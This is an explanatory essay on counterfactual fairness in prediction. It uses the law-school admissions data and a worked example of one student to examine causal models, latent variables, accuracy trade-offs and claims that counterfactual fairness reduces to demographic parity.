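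Neither 2017 graph has an arrow from GPA to LSAT, but the graph in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) does. The paper uses this graph to compute counterfactual scores for black students in the law-school data. Its method follows the order of the arrows, finding the counterfactual GPA first and then the LSAT score that goes with it. At each step it matches positions in two distributions instead of using an additive equation. The results were similar to those of Fairadapt, another method that starts from a graph.

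Dana's case shows when the extra arrow matters. Let the new equation be

LSAT = 23.8 − 4.8R + 4 × GPA + ε_L

The group averages are still 37 and 31. Dana's GPA of 3.2 now accounts for part of her score, since 23.8 − 4.8 + 12.8 = 31.8, and her LSAT error falls from 3 to 2.2. When R changes to 0, her GPA rises to 3.5 as before, and her LSAT score becomes

23.8 + 4 × 3.5 + 2.2 = 40

The answer has not changed. Race now lowers LSAT by 4.8 points directly and by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points through GPA, for the same total of 6 points. Dana's old error of 3 points also splits into 0.8 from her better-than-average GPA and 2.2 from everything else. The original equations could already represent the arrow from GPA to LSAT as a correlation between the two errors.

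This agreement depends on the equations being linear with the same slope in both groups. Suppose each GPA point added four LSAT points in group 0 but two in group 1, with the group averages unchanged. Dana's error would then be 2.6 and her counterfactual score 37 + 0.8 + 2.6 = 40.4.

The arrow also matters if only some effects of race are unfair. Suppose a law school accepts race's effect on GPA, including whatever that does to LSAT, but objects to the direct effect on LSAT. Dana's GPA then stays at 3.2, race changes only in the equation for LSAT, and her LSAT score becomes

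23.8 + 4 × 3.2 + 2.2 = 38.8

If the school instead objected only to the route through GPA, her score would be 35.2. The graph without the arrow cannot distinguish these cases, because its six points all come through the direct route.

The path-specific answer also depends on the slope. If each GPA point adds c points to LSAT and the group averages stay the same, removing only the direct effect gives Dana a score of 40 − 0.3c. If students with poor grades prepare harder for the test, as suggested earlier, c would be negative and her score would be above 40.

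### The equations for knowledge

Kusner and colleagues' level 2 model replaces the error terms with a single latent variable and some randomness:

K ~ N(0, 1)  
GPA ~ N(b_G + k_G K + r_G R + s_G S, σ_G)  
LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + k_L K + r_L R + s_L S))  
FYA ~ N(k_F K + r_F R + s_F S, 1)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and N(m, s) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each k is the weight of knowledge in one equation. Giving K a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is only a choice of units, since knowledge has no natural scale.

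Because of the exponential, adding a weight changes the expected score by a percentage. If group averages of 37 and 31 come entirely from the race weight, changing R from 1 to 0 multiplies every expected LSAT score by 37/31, or about 1.19. A student in group 1 with an expected score of 34 would move to 40.6, and one with an expected score of 25 would move to 29.8. The additive equation would give 40 and 31. The two forms nearly agree for Dana, but under the exponential, students with higher expected scores lose more points from being in group 1, while under the additive equation everyone in the group loses the same number.

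It also makes rounding matter more. Kusner and colleagues report weights of 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women in the GPA equation, and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation, and conclude that sex has a very weak effect on both scores. The GPA weights differ by 0.13 grade points, but the LSAT weights could differ by almost 0.1 before rounding, which would change an expected score of 37 by nearly four points. So we can't conclude from the published figures alone that the effect on LSAT is small.

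### Checking the distributions

The normal distribution approximates GPA reasonably well except at the top of the scale. White students in Wightman's table had a mean GPA of 3.26 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so a normal distribution would put about 1% of them above the maximum of 4.2.

The equation for FYA has a less obvious fault. It sets the variance due to chance alone to 1, but LSAC standardised these grades, so their total variance is also about 1. That leaves no variance for knowledge, race or sex to explain. An analyst could fix this by estimating the variance due to chance from the data, as is already done for GPA.

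A Poisson distribution was probably attractive because LSAT scores are positive whole numbers. But it suits counts with no upper limit, and the scores vary too little to fit it even when all students are pooled. When the scores are separated by race, the fit is worst for white students. Within each racial group, any variance above the mean should come from differences in knowledge and sex.

| Group | Students | Mean LSAT | Variance | Variance left for knowledge and sex |
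|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,142 | 37.5 | 23.9 | −13.6 |
| Asian American | 868 | 36.1 | 34.0 | −2.1 |
| Hispanic | 482 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 2.6 |
| Black | 1,268 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 4.4 |

For white students, the Poisson equation produces more random variation than the total variation in their actual scores. It also predicts that groups with higher average scores will have more spread-out scores, but white students have the highest mean and the smallest variance. Part of the reason may be that law schools reject many applicants with low scores, but the equation is supposed to describe the students who enrolled.

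The misfit affects what the analyst infers about individuals. A model that overstates the noise in LSAT scores will tend to give them too little weight as evidence of knowledge. A normal distribution with its own variance would be a better choice, and would also make Dana's knowledge much easier to calculate.

### Inferring Dana's knowledge

Measure both scores in standard deviations from the average of Dana's group, and suppose the standard deviations are 0.4 for GPA and 5 for LSAT. Her errors of 0.2 and 3 become 0.5 and 0.6. Let the equations for these standardised residuals be

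GPA residual = 0.5K + noise with variance 0.75  
LSAT residual = 0.6K + noise with variance 0.64

The numbers 0.5 and 0.6 are called loadings. Each residual has a variance of 1, and knowledge accounts for 0.25 of it in GPA and 0.36 in LSAT. The model implies a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 between the two residuals, a little above the 0.25 that Wightman reports for the scores themselves.

Abduction now gives a range of values for K instead of a single one. Before the analyst sees any scores, K has mean 0 and variance 1. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and each score adds to it an amount equal to its squared loading divided by its noise variance:

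Precision = 1 + 0.5²/0.75 + 0.6²/0.64 ≈ 1.90  
Mean of K = (0.5 × 0.5/0.75 + 0.6 × 0.6/0.64) / 1.90 ≈ 0.47  
Standard deviation of K = 1/√1.90 ≈ 0.73

Dana's knowledge is probably above average, but we can't infer much about it from two scores. The standard deviation has fallen only from 1 to 0.73, and the chance that her knowledge is below average is still about one in four.

The Poisson equation gives no such simple formula for K, so Kusner and colleagues inferred it using Stan, a programming language for statistical models. In the general form of their algorithm, the computer draws many plausible values of the latent variables for each student, and each draw becomes a row in the predictor's training data.

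In the normal version, the estimate of K can also be written as

0.35 × GPA residual + 0.49 × LSAT residual

The residuals are the level 3 errors in different units. Level 2 combines them into one number, with weights that depend on how well each score measures knowledge. A student with a weak GPA and a strong LSAT score can therefore have the same estimated K as a student with a strong GPA and a weak LSAT score, but a level 3 predictor could still give them different predictions.

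Changing Dana's race doesn't change K, but her counterfactual LSAT score depends on whether the analyst keeps the noise that affected her actual score. If so, her score is again 40. If the analyst holds only K fixed and draws new noise, her expected score is 37 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.47, or about 38.4, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. A predictor that uses only K gives the same forecast in both cases, so the choice matters mainly when the analyst needs the counterfactual scores themselves, for example to test another predictor.

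A regression cannot show whether GPA affects LSAT. With the same correlation of 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.4 for GPA and 5 for LSAT, students in the same group whose GPAs differ by one point will differ by 0.3 × 5/0.4 = 3.75 LSAT points on average. Knowledge produces this slope without any arrow from GPA to LSAT. An analyst who found a slope of about 4 and drew the arrow would put Dana's path-specific score at 38.8, when the right answer could be 40.

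### Whether K is knowledge

An analyst cannot tell from the equations whether K represents knowledge, expensive tutoring, skill at exams or something else that raises all three scores. The equations also don't determine whether a high K means high or low grades, because reversing the sign of K and of its three weights leaves the distribution of every score unchanged.

Nor can the correlations between the three scores show that they have a single common cause. In a linear version of the model there are three correlations and three loadings, so the analyst can simply solve for the loadings. The one for GPA, for example, is given by

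(GPA loading)² = r(GPA, LSAT) × r(GPA, FYA) / r(LSAT, FYA)

where each r is a correlation among students of the same race and sex. Almost any three positive correlations have a solution, including correlations produced by several different causes. A fourth measure of knowledge, such as a test with no connection to admissions, would give the analyst something to check.

Silva uses the term reification for treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause, and he says he has done this himself. He now regards the names in the 2017 paper as mostly a teaching device, although he thinks they can be useful at level 2 when the analyst has an explicit model of how each score measures the latent variable. The 2017 advice was to base latent variables on "explicit domain knowledge". For law students, that would mean evidence about what the LSAT and college grades measure, and whether they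 measure it equally well in every group.

The supplement to the 2017 paper includes a model of police stops in New York that has the same structure, with a latent variable called "Criminality" in place of "Knowledge". Kusner and colleagues use this model as an illustration and do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it. Few readers would accept that a man's inferred "Criminality" is a fact about him just because the equations fit. Inferred "Knowledge" deserves the same caution, even though its more flattering name makes it easier to accept.

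### Counterfactuals that the data cannot determine

Dana's counterfactual score of 40 cannot be tested, like Alice's counterfactual outcome in the drug trial. Every student has two potential scores, one for each value of R, and no data can show how the two are related.

Silva writes an equation that leaves this relation open. With a mean of 37 in group 0, a mean of 31 in group 1 and a standard deviation of 5 in both, it becomes

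LSAT = 37 + U₀ if R = 0  
LSAT = 31 + U₁ if R = 1

Each student has both errors, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ = 1, the two errors are equal and this is the additive equation. For any other value, the scores in each group have exactly the same distribution as before, but the counterfactuals change. Dana's U₁ is 3, so her expected score in group 0 is

37 + ρ × 3

| ρ | Dana's expected LSAT with R = 0 | Standard deviation | Effect of race across students |
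|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 6 points for everyone |
| 0.5 | 38.5 | 4.3 | Average 6, standard deviation 5 |
| 0 | 37 | 5 | Average 6, standard deviation 7.1 |
| −1 | 34 | 0 | Average 6, standard deviation 10 |

An equation like LSAT = 37 − 6R + ε specifies two averages, but using a single ε also means assuming ρ = 1. Silva points out that experts can miss this assumption.

The last column gives a reason to doubt that commitment. With ρ = 1, every student would score exactly six points lower in group 1 than in group 0. If the effect comes from poor schools or lack of test preparation, students who had good schools and tutors should have lost fewer points, which would put ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.5, the effect varies so much that about 12% of students would have scored higher in group 1 than in group 0. Negative values of ρ are hard to believe, since they would mean that students who do best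 in one group would tend to do worst in the other.

The choice of ρ determines whether a level 3 predictor is counterfactually fair. Dana's error is 3 in group 1. If ρ = 0.5, her expected error in group 0 is only 1.5, so a predictor whose forecast rises with the error would probably give her a lower forecast there. The same predictor, fitted to the same data, is fair if ρ = 1 but not if ρ = 0.5. Silva instead proposes basing predictions on both of a student's potential scores, which don't depend on the student's actual group. But estimating the missing score also requires a value for ρ.

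De Lara shows that analysts can easily make this choice without noticing. In an additive model, everyone keeps the same rank when the cause changes, so whoever scored highest in one condition would also have scored highest in the other. Adjusting the coefficients changes the averages, which analysts can check against the data, but not this assumption about ranks. De Lara therefore proposes that analysts first fit the distribution of scores under each condition and then state separately how one person's scores are related across conditions.

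For the drug trial with Alice, De Lara offers a version between keeping her error the same and flipping its sign. In this version, a patient's errors at two doses are strongly correlated when the doses are close and less correlated when they are far apart. At doses 4 and 6 the correlation is about 0.61, so Alice's expected score at dose 6 would be about 8.0, compared with 6.9 if her error stayed the same. The law-school example has no doses, but an expert could make a similar judgement about ρ by considering how unevenly group 1's disadvantages affect its members.

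The statistician Philip Dawid has called untestable counterfactual assumptions of this kind metaphysical. De Lara accepts that they are a choice but thinks ideas such as individual fairness require them. Silva shares some of Dawid's distaste and would like more work that reports a range of answers. For example, if an expert will say only that ρ lies between 0 and 1, Dana's expected score lies between 37 and 40. *When Worlds Collide*, a companion to the 2017 paper, addresses the same difficulty by combining competing causal models instead of choosing one.

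## Building a counterfactually fair predictor and measuring its accuracy

An analyst who has accepted a set of equations can build the predictor with ordinary regression, but whether the predictor is fair depends on its inputs.

### Why leaving out race is not enough

Leaving out race made the forecasts unfair in the red-car example from Kusner and colleagues, and numbers show by how much. Let A be 0 for half of the drivers and 1 for the other half, so its variance is 0.25, and let aggressive driving U have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The taste for red cars X and the accident rate Y are

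X = A + U  
Y = U

An insurer that leaves out A and regresses Y on X gets a slope of

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8

If a driver's A changed from 0 to 1, the forecast would therefore rise by 0.8. With A as a second input, the regression gives Ŷ = X − A = U, which is fair.

This remedy fails in the law-school graph because race also has an arrow to FYA. For example, if Y = U + 0.5A, the regression on X and A gives Ŷ = X − 0.5A. This equals U + 0.5A, so the predictor reproduces the effect of A on Y.

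| Inputs | Y = U: change in forecast when A changes | Y = U: RMSE | Y = U + 0.5A: change in forecast when A changes | Y = U + 0.5A: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| X and A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the predictor that uses U is fair in both cases. When A affects Y, it is also the least accurate of the three.

Race can also affect the outcome indirectly. In another example from the 2017 paper, a city predicts arrests Y from race A and neighbourhood X. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live, and heavier policing leads to more arrests in some neighbourhoods. If Y = U + 0.5X, a regression on X and A again gives forecasts that change by 0.5 when A changes. (The paper's supplement prints the wrong coefficient on U for this case and for the one with a direct arrow, but the coefficients on A are right.) The law-school predictor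 would have the same problem if GPA and LSAT affected FYA through the choice of school, even if race had no direct effect on FYA.

### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues call their general procedure FairLearning. It needs a causal model, a training set and a measure of error, such as squared error.

1. For each person in the training set, draw several values of the latent variables from the distribution that the causal model implies for someone with that record.
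2. Make one copy of the person's record for each draw, and attach the draw to it.
3. Fit a predictor of Y to all the copies, using as inputs only the draws and any observed non-descendants of the protected attributes.
4. For a new applicant, infer the distribution of the latent variables from the applicant's record, and report the average forecast over that distribution.

Race and sex are not inputs to the predictor, but they are needed to estimate knowledge from the scores. An LSAT score of 34 suggests more knowledge in Dana's group, where the average is 31, than in the other group, where the average is 37.

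The draws do not depend on the student's first-year grade. Kusner and colleagues let the analyst use grades to fit the causal model but not to infer an individual's latent variables, because an applicant has no first-year grade yet.

Training on draws loses some accuracy when the scores leave much uncertainty about the latent variables. In the normal version of Dana's model, her estimated knowledge K averages 0.47. Suppose each unit of K adds 0.4 to a student's expected FYA. Her forecast should then be 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.19, above the average student's. But slightly more than half of the variation in the draws is random scatter unrelated to grades. A regression on the draws therefore finds a slope less than half as steep as it should be, and Dana's forecast falls to about 0.09 above average. Using each student's average K instead would avoid this. The problem does not arise at level 3,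 where each record implies a single value for each error term.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another method, from Zuo and colleagues, that combines a person's actual and counterfactual records before making a forecast. Dana's LSAT score is 34 in her own group and would be 40 in the other, so the predictor could use the average, 37, which would be the same if she had started in the other group. In the additive model, this average is her error of 3 plus a constant, so a linear predictor would make the same forecasts from the average as from the error.

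### The 2017 results

Kusner and colleagues trained four predictors of FYA on 80% of the 21,790 students and tested them on the other 20%. "Full" uses GPA, LSAT, race and sex, while "Unaware" uses only GPA and LSAT. "Fair K" uses the knowledge inferred at level 2, and "Fair Add" uses the GPA and LSAT residuals from level 3.

The paper says that all four use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but this does not fit the reported errors. If the researchers had divided FYA into high and low, coded 1 and 0, predicting 0.5 for everyone would have given an RMSE of 0.5, far lower than any they reported. They almost certainly used linear regression on the continuous grade, as Silva does in R code published in 2024.

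The 2017 table doesn't include a predictor that gives everyone the same forecast, which would be perfectly fair. *When Worlds Collide* plots one as a baseline, and two later papers give numbers for it. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) uses 20,412 white, black and Asian students and treats only race as a protected attribute. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) makes a similar comparison. The table shows the RMSE of each predictor.

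| Predictor | Kusner and colleagues | *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* | *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | Not reported | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Full | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Unaware | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Based on K | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.904 |
| Based on residuals (Fair Add) | 0.918 | Not reported | Not reported |

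Kusner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and Fair K's RMSE is only about 6% higher than Full's. But even Full is not much better than giving everyone the same forecast. In the 2023 figures, Full explains only about 11% of the variance in first-year grades. It improves on the constant forecast by 0.056, while the predictor based on K improves on it by 0.020, so using K loses nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Silva likewise describes the law-school data as having a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio.

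Only in the 2024 figures does the predictor based on K beat Unaware. The papers may have inferred K differently. For example, if the inference used the test students' own first-year grades, K would look more useful than it could be for real applicants.

Kusner and colleagues attribute Fair Add's advantage over Fair K to its stronger assumptions, but stronger assumptions need not make a predictor more accurate. If every score followed a normal distribution and the analyst estimated all the variances from the data, the level 2 model could reproduce the correlations between GPA, LSAT and FYA exactly. The best forecast from K would then match the best forecast from the two residuals. The 0.011 difference may therefore come from the poorly fitting Poisson equation for LSAT, the fixed variance in the equation for FYA, or the use of draws in training.

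### Testing predictors on simulated students

Nobody can observe the grades a student would have had as a member of another race, so Kusner and colleagues tested fairness on simulated students. They fitted the level 2 model to the real data, treated it as true, and used it to generate scores for students with their original race and sex, and again with race or sex changed. They then fitted Full and Unaware to both sets of data and compared the distributions of predicted FYA, which should match if the predictor is fair.

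The poster by Kusner and colleagues shows the results for four changes: between black and white, Asian and white, Mexican and white, and female and male. For Full, the distributions differed in all three race comparisons but hardly at all for sex. Unaware showed a similar pattern with smaller differences. Both later papers measured the distance between such distributions for race and found it six to seven times as large for Full as for Unaware.

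Leaving out race made the forecasts fairer here, although it made them less fair in the red-car example. In a linear model, changing a student's race changes Full's forecast by the entire effect of race on FYA, which is about one standard deviation for black students if race accounts for their lower grades. Unaware's forecast changes only through GPA and LSAT. Suppose it adds 0.04 for each LSAT point and 0.3 for each grade point. Changing Dana's race raises her LSAT by 6 points and her GPA by 0.3, so her forecast rises by 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The change is modest because GPA and LSAT predict first-year grades weakly, whereas X predicted the outcome much better in the red-car example.

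Kusner and colleagues explain the result for sex by its weak effects on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model. That could explain why Unaware looked fair, especially since women's higher grades and lower LSAT scores would partly cancel in a forecast. For Full to look fair, the effect of sex on FYA must also be small, because Full uses sex directly.

Matching distributions also do not prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair. If changing each student's sex in the simulation raised half of the forecasts and lowered the other half by the same amount, the overall distribution could stay the same even though every student's forecast changed. An analyst can check for this by comparing each student's two forecasts.

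A larger limitation is that the test assumes the level 2 model is true and gives no evidence for it. If race also affected knowledge (K), for example, a predictor based on K would be unfair, but a simulation without an arrow from race to K could not reveal this.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method was bound to do well in a simulation built on their own assumptions. They replied that researchers usually assess causal methods by simulation, using a true model that fits the method's assumptions. In their view, an experiment should show how methods perform with limited data, and checking the causal model is a separate step with its own literature. They left the effects of wrong assumptions to later work.

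This is a reasonable defence of simulation, but the published plots cover only Full and Unaware, so they don't show how close Fair K and Fair Add come to exact fairness with limited data. If the level 2 model were true, Fair Add would not be perfectly fair even with unlimited data, because race multiplies expected LSAT scores in that model instead of adding a fixed amount. With Dana's group averages, a student expected to score 3 points above average in group 1 would be expected to score 3.6 points above average in group 0, so Fair Add's forecast would change slightly with race.

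### Accuracy when the outcome is biased

RMSE measures how closely predictions match recorded first-year grades. Kusner and colleagues suspect those grades are biased. If they are, a predictor can gain accuracy by reproducing the bias.

With linear regression, Full and Fair Add use the same information about how students differ from others of the same race and sex. Full adds only the average differences in FYA between races and between sexes. Its mean squared error is 0.873² ≈ 0.762, compared with 0.918² ≈ 0.843 for Fair Add, so these group differences account for about 0.081. If a constant forecast would have had an RMSE of about 0.94 or 0.95, as in the later papers, more than half of Full's improvement over it came from group differences.

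If these differences are entirely unfair and an analyst removes them from the recorded grades, Fair Add's RMSE against the corrected grades would be about 0.873 and Full's would be about 0.918, the reverse of their scores against the recorded grades. Which predictor is more accurate therefore depends on whether the analyst compares forecasts with the grades students received or with the grades they would have received without the effects of race and sex.

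Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, develop this idea using a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no effect on the outcome. In that world, fairness and accuracy do not conflict. Since nobody has data from it, they approximate it by adjusting real records to remove the effects of the protected attribute. In their simulations and on mortgage data, making a predictor fairer did not reduce its accuracy measured on the adjusted records.

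The simulations can show that the adjustment works, because the researchers know what the fair world looks like. The mortgage results are weaker evidence, because removing group differences from the records tends to remove the conflict with accuracy whether those differences came from discrimination or something else. Leininger and colleagues say that assuming equal outcomes across groups makes sense if the observed differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

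Bias in first-year grades could also mean two things. Suppose Fair Add forecasts 0.2 for Dana, while Full forecasts −0.8 because her group averages one standard deviation lower. If professors mark down her group's work, 0.2 may be the better estimate of what her work deserves. But if stigma or paid work makes it harder for these students to learn, −0.8 may be the better estimate of how well she will know the law after a year. Her treatment would still be unfair, but correcting the forecast would not improve her knowledge. Silva recognises this problem and warns that life can remain hard for disadvantaged students after admission.

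Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify cases in which the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in an unbiased population. In one case, the protected attribute and the outcome are related only because people's other attributes affected whether they entered the data. In another, the outcome affected whether people entered the data, but its overall distribution is the same in the data as in the unbiased population. In both cases, the protected attribute must have no effect on the outcome.

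The law-school model does not meet this condition, because race affects FYA in it. If race affects only the marking and not the quality of students' work, FYA is a distorted measure of the true outcome. Anthis and Veitch find no simple guarantee for that case either, because the training data contain only the distorted measure. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) tries to minimise the error that a predictor would have on unbiased outcomes, but the analyst must first model how the bias arose. For law-school grades, the analyst could ask professors to re-mark a sample of anonymised exams. This could help estimate bias in the marking, but it would not measure how far unequal treatment affected what students learned.

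## Comparing the causal predictor with simply equalising groups

A law school can give every racial group the same distribution of forecasts without a causal model, by adjusting the forecasts until the groups match. This property is called demographic parity, and Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same thing. They support this with two theorems, one in each direction. The first holds under an assumption that the law-school graph already makes, but the second establishes much less than it appears to.

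### From counterfactual fairness to parity

The first theorem assumes that latent variables are independent of protected attributes. Rosenblatt and Witter infer this because no arrows point into either, but a hidden cause could still relate the two. They add that if latent variables differed between groups, a person's "worthiness" would depend on race, which is a moral reason to want independence but not evidence that it holds.

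Given the assumption, the proof is short:

1. Counterfactual fairness says that for each record x in group a, the predictions Ŷ(a, U) and Ŷ(a′, U) have the same distribution.
2. Average over all the records in group a. Ŷ(a, U) and Ŷ(a′, U) then have the same distribution across the whole group.
3. U has the same distribution in both groups, so Ŷ(a′, U) is distributed among members of group a exactly as it is among members of group a′.
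4. Members of group a actually receive Ŷ(a, U), and members of group a′ receive Ŷ(a′, U). The two groups' predictions therefore match, which is demographic parity.

Fawkes and colleagues had independently published a similar result some months earlier. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same implication for the Berkeley admissions graph without hidden causes. If the assumptions hold, a predictor that fails parity cannot be counterfactually fair, but passing parity does not show that a predictor is counterfactually fair.

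Silva accepts the theorem for the simplest graph, A → X ← U, with a predictor that uses only U. In other graphs, step 3 can fail. The predictor that added c to the forecasts of students with white mothers was counterfactually fair when only the student's race was protected, but it left a gap of 0.9c between the groups. Path-specific fairness can also conflict with parity. If a law school treats race's effect on GPA as acceptable, and its predictor adds 0.3 to the forecast for each grade point, forecasts for Dana's group will be 0.09 lower on average because of the group's lower GPA.

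Averaging over uncertain latent variables can also make the distribution of predictions differ between groups. The proof concerns predictions made from U, but the FairLearning algorithm reports an average over the values of U that fit a student's record. Suppose knowledge has the same normal distribution in two groups, but the scores account for 50% of its variance in one group and 30% in the other. Estimates of knowledge will then be more spread out in the first group. About 7.9% of its members will have an estimate more than one standard deviation of knowledge above average, compared with 3.4% in the second. The parity result in the supplement by Kusner and colleagues excludes this case, since it requires that A and X determine the latent variables exactly.

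### From parity back to counterfactual fairness

The second theorem starts with any predictor that satisfies parity and turns it into a counterfactually fair one:

1. Take each person's forecast and call it the latent variable u.
2. Because the original predictor satisfies parity, u has the same distribution in every group, as the independence assumption requires.
3. Define a new predictor that returns u whatever the value of A. Changing A then leaves the forecast alone.

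The predictor discussed earlier satisfied parity by favouring members of group 1 who had a certain trait and members of group 0 who lacked it. Under the theorem, it counts as fair because its forecasts are called latent variables. But renaming the forecasts doesn't change them, and group membership still affects them. Silva describes this mistake as reification, the same error as treating K as real knowledge because of its label.

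Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate the objection. They cite an earlier result that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance, and reply that their theorem lets them choose the model. Read that way, the theorem is true, but it shows only that the predictor is fair under some model, without giving any reason to believe that model.

Silva's counterexample subtracts the group's mean from a score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result satisfies parity, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's potential scores, which no data can reveal. An adversary could therefore accept all the data and still describe a world in which the predictor is unfair. (A predictor that gives everyone the same forecast is an exception.)

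Parity does lead to counterfactual fairness if the analyst assumes enough beforehand. Suppose X = A + ε, with ε independent of A, and consider forecasts of the form λ₁A + λ₂X. Substituting for X gives

(λ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₂ε

This is independent of A only if λ₁ = −λ₂, which leaves a multiple of ε. The forecast is then counterfactually fair, but only because the equation gives each person the same ε whichever group they are in.

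Despite these problems, some later work treats the equivalence as settled. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites both theorems and concludes that counterfactual fairness has the same failings as demographic parity.

### Two simple ways to equalise groups

Rosenblatt and Witter's practical challenge doesn't depend on the second theorem. They propose two methods that take forecasts from an ordinary model and make the groups match. The first rescales each forecast ȳ using the mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ of the person's own group, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the whole population:

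ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ

The second matches ranks. A student whose forecast is higher than 77% of their group's receives the forecast that is higher than 77% of the whole population's. (The published formula inverts the wrong function, and Silva gives the correct version.)

Suppose a model that uses every feature produces forecasts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A tenth of students belong to Dana's group, where the forecasts average −0.9. The forecasts average 0.1 in the other group, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.27. Dana's forecast is −0.7, which is 0.2 above her group's average.

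| Method | Calculation | Dana's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All features | None | −0.70 |
| Rescaling | 0.4 × 0.2/0.27 | 0.30 |
| Rank matching | 77th percentile of all forecasts, if each group's are normal | 0.28 |
| WFR | 0.1 × (−0.7) + 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Level 3 | 0 + 0.2 | 0.20 |

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses Wasserstein Fair Regression (WFR), a more refined way to equalise groups, for comparison. WFR averages the forecasts of people who hold the same rank within their own groups, weighted by group size. Dana's counterpart in the other group has a forecast of 0.3, so the weighted average is 0.2.

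In this example, the level 3 causal model gives the same forecast as the purely statistical adjustment. Least squares puts the same weights on the GPA and LSAT residuals as the full model puts on the scores themselves, because the full model's race and sex terms already account for group averages. The level 3 forecast is therefore the overall average plus Dana's distance from her own group's average.

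Rescaling and rank matching exaggerate Dana's advantage because both stretch each group's forecasts to match the spread of forecasts across the whole population. That spread includes the gap between groups, which the methods are supposed to remove.

### Results on the law-school data

Rosenblatt and Witter compared six predictors using linear regression. They call the unaware predictor "Level 1". They also tested the forecasts as they had tested the residuals, by using the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare average ranks across the four race-and-sex groups. A larger test statistic, H, means a larger difference between the groups' average ranks.

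| Predictor | RMSE | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | 829 | Almost 0 |
| Unaware | 0.933 | 221 | Almost 0 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.346 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | 69.3 | Almost 0 |
| Rescaling | 0.919 | 0.165 | 0.983 |
| Rank matching | 0.921 | 0.035 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the simple methods outperform all three levels. The simple methods are more accurate than level 2 and, like level 2, bring the groups' average ranks close together. But they beat level 3 only on parity. Level 3 is more accurate than either simple method, perhaps because it doesn't stretch the forecasts.

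Rosenblatt and Witter overstate the evidence for parity when they read the p-value of 0.951 as showing that level 2 probably satisfies it. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups do not differ, not the probability that they do not differ. The test also compares average ranks, so it can miss other important differences. Suppose forecasts are normally distributed with mean 0 in two groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The average ranks are equal, but 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second have forecasts above 2, a difference that would matter a great deal to a selective school.

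The simple methods have very high p-values because of their design. With four groups, H would average 3 if chance alone produced the differences, and a value as low as 0.035 would occur about once in 500 tries. Rank matching produces such a low value because it deliberately aligns the groups.

Level 3 fails because regression equalises average scores but not ranks. Suppose the residuals are −2, 1 and 1 in one group and −1, −1 and 2 in another. Both groups average zero, but if we rank all six residuals from lowest to highest, the average rank is 3.3 in the first group and 3.7 in the second. With thousands of students, the test can detect small differences like this. They could easily arise in LSAT scores, since the maximum score limits how far strong students can stand above their group's average.

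This result is further evidence against the additive equations, but Silva objects to treating it as a failure of counterfactual fairness itself, because a predictor based on a wrong model does not test the definition. The same caution applies to good results. Rosenblatt and Witter also measured how far each forecast would move if A changed, and levels 2 and 3 scored perfectly. They would have done so however wrong their equations were, because both use only estimated latent variables, which the calculation holds fixed.

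### The order of students within a group

Rosenblatt and Witter also propose that a fair predictor should preserve group ordering, meaning that if one member of a group ranks above another under the unfair forecasts, the same should hold under the fair ones. They argue that this makes a predictor more transparent and easier to trust. Rescaling and rank matching preserve the full model's order by design. In a random sample of 40 black men from the law-school data, the unaware, level 2 and level 3 predictors ordered the men very differently from the full model and from one another.

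The result for level 3 is surprising because, with exact least squares, the level 3 and full-model forecasts differ only by a constant within each race-and-sex group, so they must rank its members in the same order. Counterfactual fairness therefore cannot explain the change in order. One possible cause is the fitting method, Adam, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps and can stop before it reaches the best ones. The accuracy figures may reflect the same problem, since the unaware predictor did worse than level 3 here, but in 2017 Unaware had an RMSE of 0.894, much better than Fair Add's 0.918.

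Silva thinks we should expect the disagreement, because each method uses different information and first-year grades are hard to predict. This cannot explain the level 3 result, for the reason just given. It could explain part of the level 2 result, although even level 2 would preserve the full model's order if all the scores were normal and the analyst estimated every variance from the data.

His other, stronger point is that the full model's ordering of black students, which the
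method preserves, is only weakly related to how they actually performed. He took samples of 40 black students and ranked them by their actual first-year grades and by the full model's forecasts. The two rankings agreed poorly, even after rank matching.

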